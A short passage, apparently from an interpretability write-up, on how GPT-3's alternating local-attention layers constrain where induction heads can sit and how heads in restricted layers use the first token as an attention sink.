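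GPT-3 also differs from GPT-2 in that alternating layers restrict attention to nearby tokens. A previous-token head would work in any layer, but an induction head that reaches far back, or a head that collects answers from a long list of examples, would have to be in an unrestricted layer. In the restricted layers, most positions in a long text cannot attend to the first token, so heads there cannot use it as an attention sink from those positions and must switch off in some other way, if they switch off at all.
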